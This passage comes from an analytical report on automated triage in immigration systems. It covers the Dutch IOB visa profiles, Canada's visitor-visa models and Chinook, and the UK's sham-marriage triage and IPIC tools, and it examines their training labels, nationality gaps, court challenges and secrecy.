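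The ministry first hired Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of IT specialists within the Dutch government, to study the algorithm itself, and then rejected their report. The specialists had looked for bias in the link between profiles and officers' decisions. That link matters most for interpreting the gap in refusal rates, but the ministry said it had asked only about the algorithm and was already monitoring the link. It also objected that the specialists had treated the tracks as predictions of approval or refusal. One of its complaints was fair. The specialists had suggested that officers' departures from the advised track could indicate confirmation bias, but such departures are better evidence of independence.

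The ministry then turned to a Canadian company, SigmaRed Technologies, which analysed about 2.47 million applications from January 2019 to January 2024. The company compared IOB's advice with the historical data behind it and found no disproportionate discrimination by age, marital status, sex or nationality, except for Yemenis, whose ratio was 0.52 when it was supposed to be between 0.8 and 1.2.

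The ministry explained that exception by saying that Yemenis appeared in risk profiles more often than their refusal rate would suggest because an unusual number claimed asylum after getting a visa (2.02%, against 0.17% for everyone else). Yemenis made 0.121% of the applications, or about 3,000 in five years, so that is at most 60 people. The test therefore appears to have used a nationality's past refusal rate as the standard for how often IOB should flag it. If officers had refused 30% of applicants from one country and 10% from another, and IOB flagged them in the same three-to-one ratio, IOB would count as unbiased even if officers had no good reason to be stricter with the first country. The reported result also includes no combinations of characteristics, although every profile is a combination. A profile of young Surinamese men could be unfair without much changing the overall figures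 for men, young people or Surinamese applicants.

SigmaRed added that IOB only sorts applicants into categories and makes no predictions, so it cannot put anyone in the wrong group and false-positive rates are irrelevant. The minister singled out this conclusion as noteworthy. If it were right, IOB would have no objective that it could fail to meet. But the ministry defends the system by saying that it separates low-risk from higher-risk applications and that, without it, people who would stay illegally would get in. Those are claims about what applicants will do, and they can be wrong. In the same answer, the minister promised continuous monitoring to identify potential misclassifications, which makes sense only if IOB can misclassify applicants.

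### Still in use, and now in court

The Algorithm Register still listed IOB as active in March 2025. That June, a note from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) reported that a ministry-wide inventory had found no high-risk AI system and one "impactful" algorithm, which the consular department had published in 2023. The register classes IOB as impactful but describes its impact as minimal, because a track is never a ground for refusal. It also states that the ministry has carried out a human rights assessment and that the text will follow. The ministry has not announced any decision to drop nationality from the profiles.

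Applicants have since begun to challenge IOB in court. On 29 July 2026 the District Court of The Hague ruled on the case of an Iranian woman whom the ministry had refused a visa for lack of economic and social ties to Iran. According to *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (Rechtspraak, 2026), a newsletter of the Dutch judiciary, the court found that the use of IOB did not make this refusal unlawful, but that the minister had breached the duties to give reasons and be transparent by not mentioning IOB in the decision. It also found that the ministry should have given the woman a hearing. The court upheld her appeal on those points but let the effects of the refusal stand, so she did not get a visa.

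A Moroccan woman who wants to visit her husband in the Netherlands has been fighting a visa refusal since September 2023. She too learned of IOB only during the proceedings, as Serdouni reports in *Nederland weigert visum aan Marokkaanse, daarna duikt geheim algoritme op*. In August 2025 the court found the refusal poorly reasoned and told the ministry to explain what part the algorithm had played. The ministry eventually gave the judges the profiles in force at the time, but asked them to keep these from the woman and her lawyer. The court agreed on 16 September 2026, accepting that future applicants could tailor their applications to the profiles or try different consulates. The ministry says that she matched none of the profiles, a claim the judges still have to check and she cannot check herself.

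The argument for secrecy implies that the ministry still uses profiles of this kind and that they change slowly. IOB replaces its profiles every month, so a set from 2023 would help an applicant in 2026 only if the current ones are much the same. Stable profiles could reflect lasting differences in how visitors behave, or three more years of officers scrutinizing the same people most closely.

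## Canada's visitor visa triage: learning to predict what officers would approve

The British and Dutch tools sorted visa applications, but officers still decided every part of each one. In Canada, software approves the eligibility of visitors whose applications look routine. An officer then runs security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The model predicts whether an officer at the immigration department, IRCC, would probably approve the file.

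Under the legal test, however, visitors must establish that they will leave Canada by the end of their authorised stay. In the notation used earlier, Y is an officer's approval and Y* is the visitor's compliance.

### How an application reaches a tier

Lucia Nalbandian, a researcher at Ryerson University in Toronto, approached 198 people who worked for IRCC or Canada's immigration tribunal to find out how the system worked. About 89% declined to take part. Her paper, *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021), reconstructs the process from interviews with the rest. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* adds details from documents obtained through access-to-information requests.

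The software first applies rules that experienced officers wrote. IRCC's Beijing office drew up the rules for Chinese applications using statistics, trends and historical data. The rules flag files with signs that the applicant may be ineligible or a security risk, and files that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. Any file that triggers one of these rules goes straight to an officer.

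The remaining files go through rules that software derived from past applications. Analysts gave a statistics program the details of each past file and whether it was approved or refused. The program tried millions of combinations of characteristics and kept those that consistently led to the same outcome. These combinations form a decision tree, which sorts every file into one of its final groups, called leaves. Each leaf has a confidence level, which reflects how consistently past files in that leaf received the same decision.

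The model then assigns each file a tier. Tier 1 is for the simplest files, such as those from returning visitors with good travel records, and the software approves their eligibility. Officers assess eligibility themselves in Tiers 2 and 3. They can reopen a Tier 1 approval, but IRCC tells them to do so only if something relevant comes up during the admissibility check or when they verify the passport. A director general is formally responsible for the automatic approval decisions but does not see the individual files at this stage.

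### From two countries to the whole world

IRCC tested the approach on Chinese applications in 2017, put it into regular use in April 2018 and extended it to India the same year. The two countries accounted for 52% of visitor visa applications in 2018, so they offered plenty of data and a large time saving. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), the department updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports spending of about C$15 million on advanced analytics over five years and says the system made eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster.

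The department has since built similar models for spouses and partners and for visitors who want to extend their stay. According to the Open Government Portal, it released an impact assessment for a Study Permit Extension Eligibility Model on 12 November 2025. The portal's summary describes a tool to streamline eligibility decisions but does not specify whether it learns from past files. Some related tools do not learn this way. For example, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists only officer-written rules for work permit extensions. Such rules can still be bad, but they don't come from a model fitted to past approvals.

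### What a model inherits from officers

Because the model imitates officers, it picks up changes in policy and local habits as well as any prejudice. Meurrens Law's *Temporary Resident Visa Statistics* gives the share of visitor visa applications that officers approved:

| Country | 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 80% | 70% | 58% | 44% | 44% |
| Bangladesh | 64% | 48% | 53% | 53% | 63% |
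| China | 85% | 88% | 89% | 88% | 87% |

The approval rate for Chinese applicants barely changed, which made China a good country to start with. Algeria's fell by 26 percentage points in three years. Applicants may have become weaker or officers stricter, but the label is "refused" either way. The first models were trained on files from about 2015 to 2017. An Algerian model trained on those years would have predicted a much higher approval rate than officers produced in 2018, and the approval data would not have shown which standard was better.

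Officers' standards can shift quickly. *Canada rejected 2.3 million visas in 2024* (Singh, 2025) reports that the combined refusal rate for visitors, students and workers rose from 35% in 2023 to 50% in 2024. Applicants' intentions are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Regular retraining helps a model match officers' current decisions, but if officers began refusing many applicants without justification, the model would learn to predict those refusals too.

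There is also some evidence of prejudice in the department. In a brief to Parliament, the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo cited focus groups in which IRCC staff described colleagues calling certain African countries "the dirty 30" (Bellissimo (2022), in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*). A parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias was a factor in low study permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Neither finding measures bias in visitor visas, but both give good reason to doubt that the department's past decisions reliably show who deserved approval.

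A cut-off can make a modest bias much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software automatically approves everyone in a group if officers approved at least 90% of that group's past files. Officers approved 95% of one group and 85% of another, although the two were equally likely to comply. Everyone in the first group then gets automatic approval and nobody in the second does, so a gap of ten percentage points in officers' approvals becomes a gap of 100 points in automatic approvals.

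Past decisions can also affect a person's later applications. IRCC's example of a simple application is one from someone it approved to visit in the previous ten years. If that person came and left on time, the visit is evidence of compliance. But an eligible applicant whom an officer wrongly refused has had no chance to build such a record.

### What 99% agreement means

Every day, IRCC sends 10% of Tier 1 files to officers for a full assessment without telling them that the software has already approved these applicants. It then compares the two decisions. Nalbandian reports that they matched 99% of the time from the launch until 19 February 2020.

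This is a better check than the Home Office's, because British officers could see the colour rating before they made their decisions. The model also matched officers' decisions more often than it would have by approving everybody, which would have produced a match about 88% of the time, the rate at which officers approved Chinese applications.

The check still compares the software with officers' decisions, so it misses any mistake the model has learned from officers. It also covers only Tier 1, so it can catch the software approving someone an officer would refuse, but not the mistake that hurts applicants, which is holding back someone who belonged in Tier 1.

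The 99% figure implies an approval rate on eligibility of about 99% for Tier 1 up to February 2020. The rate for the other files depends on how many were in Tier 1. With China's overall rate of 88% in 2018, officers would have approved about 84% of the rest if Tier 1 held a quarter of the files, 77% if it held half and 55% if it held three quarters. Even at 55%, most people whom the software did not approve would have got their visas. Approval rates for other countries were generally lower. IRCC's *Q-1309* (2023) gives overall visitor visa approval rates of 70% for 2018 and 64% for 2019.

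IRCC does collect something closer to Y*. It tracks "adverse behaviour" by people it has admitted, and Bellissimo writes that it uses data on non-compliant visitors to retrain the model. This could correct some of the errors officers make by trusting the wrong applicants, but not those they make by refusing people who would have complied, because the department can't observe how refused applicants would have behaved. Nalbandian could not establish how the department records adverse behaviour or how much it affects the model. As with the Dutch tracks, comparing overstaying among visitors admitted from each tier would be far more informative.

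### Software that can approve but not refuse

The models are not allowed to refuse an application or recommend refusal. This limit is valuable because a software error, such as a misread bank statement or a bad rule, cannot by itself cause a refusal. Only an officer can refuse an application, and the officer must give reasons that a court can review. If the model wrongly leaves someone out of Tier 1, an officer assesses the application, as happened with every application before the pilot.

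Since 2023 IRCC has also used an Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that an applicant had tried to misuse the system, for example with forged documents. Staff use these patterns to choose new applications for further verification. Like the deception refusals behind Britain's CARS list, the confirmed cases document applicants' conduct, but officers find fraud only where they look for it. IRCC says it does not share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide applications.

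A more basic objection is that approving some applicants affects everyone else in the queue. Das and colleagues argue that the gains go mainly to applicants who were already in a good position, while complex cases keep waiting. How the others fare depends on what the department does with the time it saves. Suppose it has 1,000 files, of which 600 are routine and take an officer 10 minutes each, and 400 are complex and take 20, for a total of 14,000 minutes. If software takes over the routine files and staffing stays the same, officers can spend all 14,000 minutes on complex files, which need only 8,000, and the backlog shrinks quickly. If the department cuts staff to match the smaller workload, applicants with routine files still gain, but those with complex files wait as long as before.

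In its 2026 briefing, IRCC says that staff cuts are unrelated to AI tools and concedes that complexity will always be a key factor in waiting times. Comparing each tier's waiting times before and after the launch would show who has benefited.

The objection about closer scrutiny is harder to test. The department says officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, and it trains them not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. But officers can often guess that the software did not find a file routine. If half of 1,000 files were in Tier 1, officers would receive 500 files from the other tiers for full assessment and 50 from the blind check, so there would be a 91% chance that any given file was one the software had not found routine. Officers would also see far fewer easy files, which could make a decent application look worse than it used to.

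Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers who see a high-risk flag become more likely to search for reasons to refuse. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that is right, people outside Tier 1 may be more at risk of a hurried refusal than of too much scrutiny.

### What the official reviews checked

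Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems within its scope. The assessment is an online questionnaire whose weighted answers add up to an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Systems at level 2 or above need a peer review (Government of Canada, 2025). The 2018 models predated these rules, which served only as a guide for systems already in use. IRCC published an assessment of the visitor visa triage on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the worldwide expansion.

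The assessment rated the system at level 2, which means moderate and reversible effects. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation. IRCC reported that it had tested for bias, analysed effects by gender, kept audit trails and consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. Much of the supporting material is not public. Das and colleagues found little detail on which features the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the tiers affect what happens to applicants. The assessment also did not cover nationality or wealth in any depth.

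IRCC answered that the system has "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only approvals. That answer leaves out the effect of missed approvals. Someone who misses a wedding because an officer did not reach the file in time suffers a significant loss that can't be reversed.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, peer-reviewed the model in 2018, before the first launch. It examined how IRCC trained and tested the model, how it handled the relatively small number of refusals and how well it documented the work. The council called the methodology "excellent" and endorsed retraining every three months. These checks are useful, but they concern how well the model learns its labels. The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, which would at best have imitated officers more closely.

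The council did not evaluate how officers made their decisions, and Nalbandian points out that its review amounted to the government assessing itself. IRCC warns in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything in the later directive. The review also came more than three years before the model for the rest of the world.

IRCC's later *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* paid more attention to monitoring after launch. In it, the department promised random manual assessments twice a week, partly to guard against officers relying too heavily on the tool, and regular statistics to ensure that applicants have equitable access. The visitor visa model went into service with a narrower review, even though it is riskier and learns from past decisions, while the work permit tool uses only rules written by officers.

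### What applicants can see

Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, compared the impact assessment and the peer review with what applicants write on Reddit. They first sorted the contents of the two documents under three headings: bureaucratic procedure, human discretion and the algorithm. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely analysed the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas, about 5% of the total.

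One person posted that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay, which was insufficient according to the refusal letter. Other applicants tried to work out how much money to show, whether a US visa would speed up their applications, or whether to apply with their families or alone. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once wondered whether they should apply again before the birth or wait, in case another refusal hurt their chances later.

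The researchers found three mismatches between the official account of the system and applicants' accounts. IRCC can explain its model to reviewers, but applicants have to guess the criteria from other people's results. The official documents present the rules as uniform, whereas applicants believe that nationality and place of application matter. The assessment rates the effects as moderate, while applicants describe delays that disrupt jobs, births and weddings.

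The first finding is the strongest because it comes from comparing what the department discloses with what applicants ask. The posts are weaker evidence about the triage itself, because they rarely mention an algorithm and fully manual processing can also produce vague refusals and long waits. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample. IRCC keeps its rules confidential to prevent fraud, but the study suggests that applicants who have to guess at them may start to tailor or misstate their evidence, which gives officers more to verify.

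### Chinook and the Federal Court

Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC has used since 2018, is separate from the triage models, though people often confuse them. It copies details from the case system into a spreadsheet so that officers can view many applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches. Officers can add risk indicators and words for it to flag, and a notes generator supplies standard wording for refusals. IRCC (2024) told Parliament that officers may use Chinook for visitor visas, study permits and work permits.

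Chinook has no learned model and makes no predictions, so it has no target to misspecify. Critics worry that it encourages officers to skim the evidence and issue stock refusals. A message in the software reminds officers that Chinook does not replace reading the documents. A hasty refusal written with Chinook can still affect triage, because it becomes a label in the files that a triage model may later learn from.

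Most of the known court challenges concern Chinook. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that artificial intelligence had produced IRCC's decision to refuse him a work permit. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, the Federal Court held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and that the test is whether a decision is reasonable and fair. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a later case that failed because the applicant's concerns about Chinook were speculation without clear evidence.

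The court case *Luk* (2024) is closer to the triage models because the argument was about AI in general. An officer had refused a study permit for a diploma in baking and pastry arts because he or she doubted that the applicant would leave Canada afterwards. According to HR Insider's *Is a Decision Maker's Use of AI Unfair* (2024), the court held that using AI does not in itself make a decision unfair.

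Applicants can still win on other grounds. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that in *Mehrara* (2024), the court set aside a refusal because the officer's reasons were inadequate. But the same ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the software, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

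This approach works fairly well for Chinook, since a judge can read an officer's reasons and see whether they address the evidence. It does little to check the triage models, because applicants go to court over refusals and the models don't issue any. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage classification, and that the records they can get contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role.

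## Two UK enforcement tools: sham-marriage triage and the ranking of removal cases

The Home Office also uses automated tools on people already in the UK. One picks out couples whose wedding plans officials should investigate. The other, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), ranks existing cases and suggests what enforcement staff should do next. Both tools direct officials towards people they may investigate or remove, unlike Canada's visa software, which can spare an applicant scrutiny but cannot recommend a refusal.

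### From the register office to an investigation

Couples in the UK must notify a registrar before they marry or form a civil partnership. The registrar must refer them to the Home Office if either partner is subject to immigration control, as the legal charity Public Law Project (2021) explains. People are generally subject to immigration control if they are not British or Irish citizens and have neither settled status nor a suitable visa. Registrars can also report couples they suspect of a sham marriage, meaning one whose purpose is to get round immigration law.

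The Home Office has automated part of this work since March 2015 and introduced a machine-learned system in April 2019, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination*. The earlier system applied fixed rules, which the department conceded left an opportunity for "explicit discrimination". The newer one is a random forest, according to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a different random sample of past cases, and combines their votes. The Home Office built this one from the marriage referrals it had received over a three-year period, but did not specify the dates.

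Registrars send the couple's details through data feeds, according to *The Home Office Laboratory*, a book chapter on the department's automated systems. In 2019 the model used eight criteria, three of which are public: the registrar's observation of unusual behaviour by the couple, the number of trips they have taken together, and their age difference. By early 2023 it used six. The Home Office did not tell Public Law Project when or why it had changed the criteria, so nobody outside the department knows whether the three public ones are still in use.

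Couples who pass get a green rating and are not investigated. Those who fail get a red rating, and officials may interview them, ask for proof of their relationship and delay the wedding, often without telling them that software played a part. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University describes a couple whom the Home Office reportedly ruled non-compliant for not providing six months of statements from a bank account they had opened four months earlier. Non-compliant couples have to start the process again, even if their relationship is genuine. In another case, officials detained a man for four months after a dawn raid before accepting that his relationship was real. Neither account establishes that the tool flagged the couple, but both show what an investigation can involve.

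### What officials record as a sham

The tool is meant to find couples whose relationship is not genuine. Nobody can observe that directly, so the closest record in the files is an official's finding. Under the Home Office's *Suitability sham marriage or civil partnership*, staff may refuse or cancel someone's permission to stay if they consider it more likely than not that the person knowingly entered a sham marriage or tried to. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Sadovska* that the burden of proof is on the Home Office.

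A sham finding is a better label than a visa refusal because it requires the department to make a positive case about a particular couple, whereas an officer can refuse a visa if the applicant fails to prove something. But the finding still depends on how hard officials looked and what they regarded as suspicious. It is also unclear which records the Home Office used. In its equality assessment, a document on how a policy affects protected groups, the department says only that the tool draws on "historic outcomes and associated data on sham marriages". If those outcomes included non-compliance, the model would have learned to associate missing paperwork with shams.

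The Home Office used the old rules to choose which couples to investigate, so the training data would contain few findings about couples those rules had cleared. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the Home Office can fill the gap by investigating a small random sample of the couples the tool passes. That would let it estimate how many sham marriages the tool misses, though it would mean questioning some couples only for research. The Home Office has not reported doing this.

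### The gaps between nationalities

The equality assessment includes a graph of how often couples failed, grouped by their nationalities. Joseph Tomlinson, the legal scholar whose work on the visa tool appeared earlier, described the graph in evidence to the First-tier Tribunal (2023), which hears freedom-of-information appeals. He had previously been Public Law Project's research director.

| Nationality of at least one partner | Share failing triage | Marriages triaged |
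|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian, Greek | 20% to 25% | Under 500 |
| Romanian, Albanian | 20% to 25% | Over about 1,250 |
| Pakistani | About 15% | Over about 1,250 |
| Indian | About 10% | Over about 1,250 |

These figures are approximate, and the graph does not label any other nationalities. They also describe couples, not individuals. When the Home Office introduced the tool, EU citizens could live in the UK freely, so a registrar would normally have referred a Greek or Romanian because of the other partner's status. The rates for those nationalities therefore largely reflect marriages between EU citizens and people from elsewhere, who could gain a right to stay by marrying. Since July 2021, EU citizens have generally needed settled or pre-settled status, or a pending application for it, to avoid being referred on their own account. A model built from pre-2019 referrals was therefore trained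 on couples whose legal incentives differed from those of couples referred now.

The Home Office says that couples with these nationalities are more likely to meet the combination of criteria. It did not regard this as indirect discrimination "but a record of those nationalities involved". That explanation describes how the gap arises, but the law also requires a justification.

Tomlinson's own comparison is not much help either. He compared the failure rates with the number of migrants of each nationality in the UK and suggested that a consistent tool would fail people in proportion to those numbers. But a failure rate already accounts for a group's size, and there is no reason for larger groups to have higher rates. He acknowledged that the population data did not directly fit the question.

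A better test would be to compare the share of failed couples of each nationality whose marriages turned out to be shams. If investigators found a sham in 60% of the Indian couples who failed but only 15% of the Greek ones, the tool would be sending Greek couples to investigation on much weaker grounds. This test would not be conclusive, because the investigators might be biased too, but it would be far more informative than the failure rates. Public Law Project says there is no public evidence, apart from the tool's own results, that people of the nationalities with high failure rates are more likely to be involved in sham marriages.

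### How age difference can stand in for nationality

The Home Office has denied that nationality is an input, according to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism read the equality assessment as saying that the process uses nationality data, though nationality alone does not determine the result. The gaps could arise whether or not the tool uses nationality.

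Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, gave the tribunal an explanation based on age difference. A large age gap might be a good sign of a sham marriage among most couples but ordinary in a minority group where such gaps are customary. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 couples, 10% of each group are shams. In the majority, 60% of sham couples and 5% of genuine ones have a large age gap. In the minority, 25% of both sham and genuine couples do.

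| | Couples | Shams | Couples with a large age gap | Genuine couples among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 900 | 945 (10.5%) | 405 (43%) |
| Minority | 1,000 | 100 | 250 (25%) | 225 (90%) |

Of couples with a large age gap, 47% are shams, against 5% of the rest, so a model that uses only the age gap fails every couple with a large one. The minority's failure rate is more than twice the majority's, although both groups are equally honest. Nine in ten of the minority couples the model sends to investigation are genuine, and it misses 75 of the minority's 100 shams. This happens even though the labels here are perfect and neither officials nor registrars are prejudiced.

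Giving the model each couple's nationality would solve this problem, because it could then learn that age gaps do not indicate sham marriage among the minority. But using nationality raises the issue of ministerial authorisation under the Equality Act, and Public Law Project found no sign that the Home Office had sought one. Excluding nationality protects people from being scored as higher risk because of their passport, but it can also lead the model to count an innocent custom against them.

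Binns described several other ways a gap could arise. Registrars may find a couple's behaviour unusual because they don't know the couple's culture, and their observations feed directly into the model. Investigators who believe that a ten-year age difference is suspicious may examine such couples more closely and so find more shams among them, as with the extra scrutiny of listed nationalities in the visa system. Shams may also be more common among some nationalities. Binns did not claim to know which explanation was right, but he told the tribunal that the criteria would help to establish this and that the weights were not needed.

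### What the tribunal kept secret

Public Law Project first asked for the criteria in November 2020. The Home Office withheld most of them, the Information Commissioner agreed, and the charity appealed. It wanted the names of the remaining five criteria, but not their weights. It also wanted any further information the Home Office held on how the tool affected different nationalities, including the data behind the graph. The tribunal heard the case on 6 January 2023 and dismissed the appeal. It ruled that the data behind the graph fell outside the charity's original request.

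The tribunal accepted that people who knew the criteria could adapt their behaviour or their answers to officials. The charity had replied that some features are impossible to fake and that others would be hard to exploit without knowing the weights. It added that the Home Office had already disclosed one criterion, shared travel, which a couple can arrange. These points are fair, but they apply better to individual couples than to organised gangs. Someone who arranges sham marriages for money can choose partners of similar age, even though a couple cannot change their ages. The tribunal also worried that outsiders could piece together separate disclosures, and said the Home Office was best placed to judge the harm.

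The panel went further than the department had on discrimination, saying that all parties accepted the potential for bias and that "there will be some indirect discrimination". But it doubted that publishing the criteria would help anyone understand or reduce the problem, since registrars' referrals could have a similar effect before the tool was involved. It added that the charity had demonstrated indirect discrimination without the criteria and could take the issue to another court.

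Public Law Project understandably emphasised this passage, but it has limited legal weight. The tribunal was deciding a dispute about access to information. The Home Office was not a party, so it had not presented a justification for the gaps, and without one the tribunal could not decide whether they were unlawful.

Some of its reasoning is also hard to follow. It first agreed that the model was "an autonomous computerised decision-making system", but later discounted the need for openness because the process was not solely automated. It said that the investigation, not the triage, affects a couple, although the triage determines which couples are investigated. It also noted that individuals can use data protection law to ask about the logic of automated decisions, but that right is little use to a couple who do not know that software rated them.

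### A challenge without a judgment

On 16 February 2023 Public Law Project sent the Home Office a formal letter, the first stage of a judicial review. The charity argued that the tool appeared to discriminate indirectly by nationality, that the department had not met its duty to consider equality and that the secrecy broke data protection law. The equality assessment suggested that officials did not check every red rating before an investigation began, and the charity also argued that the Home Secretary could not legally leave the decision to investigate to an algorithm.

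In the correspondence that followed, the Home Office said that manual review of every red referral had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021". That largely answers the last ground for couples referred since then. It does not show what happened in the first two and a half years, or how often a reviewer disagrees with the software.

Manual review does not rule out discrimination either. Carla Clarke, the charity's legal director, told openDemocracy that there is "a clear risk" of it when one nationality is far more likely than others to face an investigation. If a gap between nationalities persists after review, reviewers may be approving the model's choices too readily, or they may have good reason to agree with those choices.

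The charity also said it would seek permission to take the tribunal's ruling to a higher court. By late 2026, neither route appears to have led to a judgment on whether the tool is lawful. In October 2026, Chiusi still listed the red and green ratings among the Home Office's automated tools.

### How IPIC ranks cases

Staff wrote IPIC's rules, and the Home Office says the tool "is not trained". The department gave its fullest public explanation to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, which published it in *Decision notice* (2024). Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. A hypothetical rule might select people who have lost their final appeal and hold a valid passport. Managers can narrow the selection to suit their priorities, and the software then returns the cases in order, with a recommended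 next action to consider.

The department has been clearer about IPIC's limits, saying that it does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail and that staff do not use it to decide whether to issue removal directions, which set out how and when someone must leave. Eastern Eye (2024), summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that IPIC has operated since 2019–20 and that it suggests enforcement actions against adults and children. Officials were then using it for removal work on a caseload of about 41,000 people. Moving a case to the top of that caseload can determine whether officials act on it this month or leave it for years, even though the move is not itself a decision to remove someone.

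The Guardian reported that the inputs included ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions. The tool might use health information to hold back action against someone who is seriously ill, or simply to record an obstacle to removal. Outsiders cannot tell which from the redacted documents, and Chiusi describes the tool as opaque.

### One click to accept

An official considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it. According to the Guardian's account of the training manuals, an official who rejects one has to tick boxes giving the reasons and write an explanation. An official who accepts one only has to click a button and confirm that the case has been updated on other systems.

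Suppose an official reviews 60 recommendations in a day, of which 10 are inappropriate. If accepting takes two minutes and rejecting takes eight, rejecting those 10 and accepting the rest takes three hours, an hour longer than accepting all 60. The timings are invented, but any system in which one choice takes more work gives a tired official a reason to make the other. Critics told the Guardian that staff may end up rubber-stamping the recommendations.

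The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and has a person review every one that would affect a migrant. Accepting a recommendation also has no automatic effect, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. These are real safeguards. Asking for an explanation with each rejection is also useful, since many similar explanations can reveal a faulty rule. But explanations for acceptances would be useful too. If an official accepts a bad recommendation without giving a reason, the file doesn't show whether they considered the case at all. Asking for a brief reason for either decision would remove most of the imbalance.

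The Home Office does not appear to have published acceptance rates. A high rate would be ambiguous anyway, because staff would also accept most recommendations if the rules were good.

### What would make a ranking right

IPIC's objective is harder to state than the marriage tool's. The Home Office says the programme saves staff time "searching for the next suitable action". Suitable could mean that the action is lawful and fair to the person, that it is likely to succeed, or that the case is more urgent than others. A person with a passport and a fixed address may be easy to remove and pose no danger, while someone with a serious criminal record may have no travel document. Ranking by likely success would put the first person ahead, while ranking by urgency would put the second ahead.

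None of the likely records measures all of this. Acceptances show only that an official did not object. An agency that judged its rules by completed removals would tend to prioritise people who are easy to find and deport, because a completed removal shows only that removal was possible. Appeals and complaints can expose some wrongful actions, but only when the people affected manage to bring them. If IPIC ranks an urgent case too low, nobody may notice, because staff are working through the cases at the top.

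The department checks its data and rules once a year using a random sample, but it has not explained what staff compare the sample with. If they check only whether a rule selected the people it was meant to select, they would catch faulty data and programming errors, but not a rule that prioritises the wrong people.

When a requester sought more detail about IPIC, the Home Office cited the Commissioner's earlier decision on the marriage criteria as a comparable case. It argued that migrants who understood the ranking could keep their own cases at the bottom, and that some redacted passages would reveal planned enforcement operations. The requester replied that nobody could manipulate their ranking without knowing the weights and controlling the factors. The Commissioner sided with the Home Office in November 2024.

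The argument about planned operations is strong, and some rules probably are open to manipulation, but the argument does not extend to results. A migrant could not avoid removal by knowing the overall rejection rate, the number of recommendations that staff later found to be wrong, or the share of failed couples in each nationality whom investigators cleared. Those figures would also show more about whether either tool works than a list of its criteria would. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* quotes Chiusi's conclusion that the Home Office's systems "operate in near-total secrecy". That is somewhat too strong for these two tools, but only because outsiders spent years asking for information about them.

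On 18 August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International filed a complaint with the Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool, used to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) challenges the large-scale processing of personal data itself, including the sensitive categories that the law specially protects. The Commissioner does not appear to have announced an outcome.

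## The US detention tool: a risk score rewritten to fit policy

US officials who override the Risk Classification Assessment have to explain why, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the record of these overrides to rewrite the tool. Officials who reject a recommendation from Britain's IPIC also have to explain why, but the Home Office has not said what it does with those explanations.

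The detention tool is a manually designed points system that recommends whom ICE should detain while the government tries to deport them. Between 2012 and 2017, officials repeatedly changed the points, thresholds and possible recommendations, until the tool could no longer recommend releasing anyone.

### What ICE has to establish

Congress requires ICE to detain some people regardless of risk, including those with certain criminal convictions. In other cases, ICE can detain the person, offer release on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains that regulations require ICE to decide each of these cases individually, based on the danger the person poses and the risk that they will flee. Because immigration detention is supposed to be civil, not punitive, the Supreme Court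 has accepted it on the same two grounds.

This gives the tool a clearer objective than IPIC has. ICE must establish whether a person, if released, would endanger others or fail to turn up for hearings or removal.

The first decision is hard to undo. A detainee can ask an immigration judge to review it, but the hearing may be weeks away and many detainees have no lawyer. According to Evans and Koulish, judges have denied bond in about 54% of these hearings since 2001, and the median bond after a hearing is $8,000. ICE does not show its risk levels to the detainee, the lawyer or the judge. This secrecy hid an apparent programming error. The tool treated violating a protection order as an offence that makes detention compulsory, although Congress had left it off the list of such offences.

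### Points, levels and recommendations

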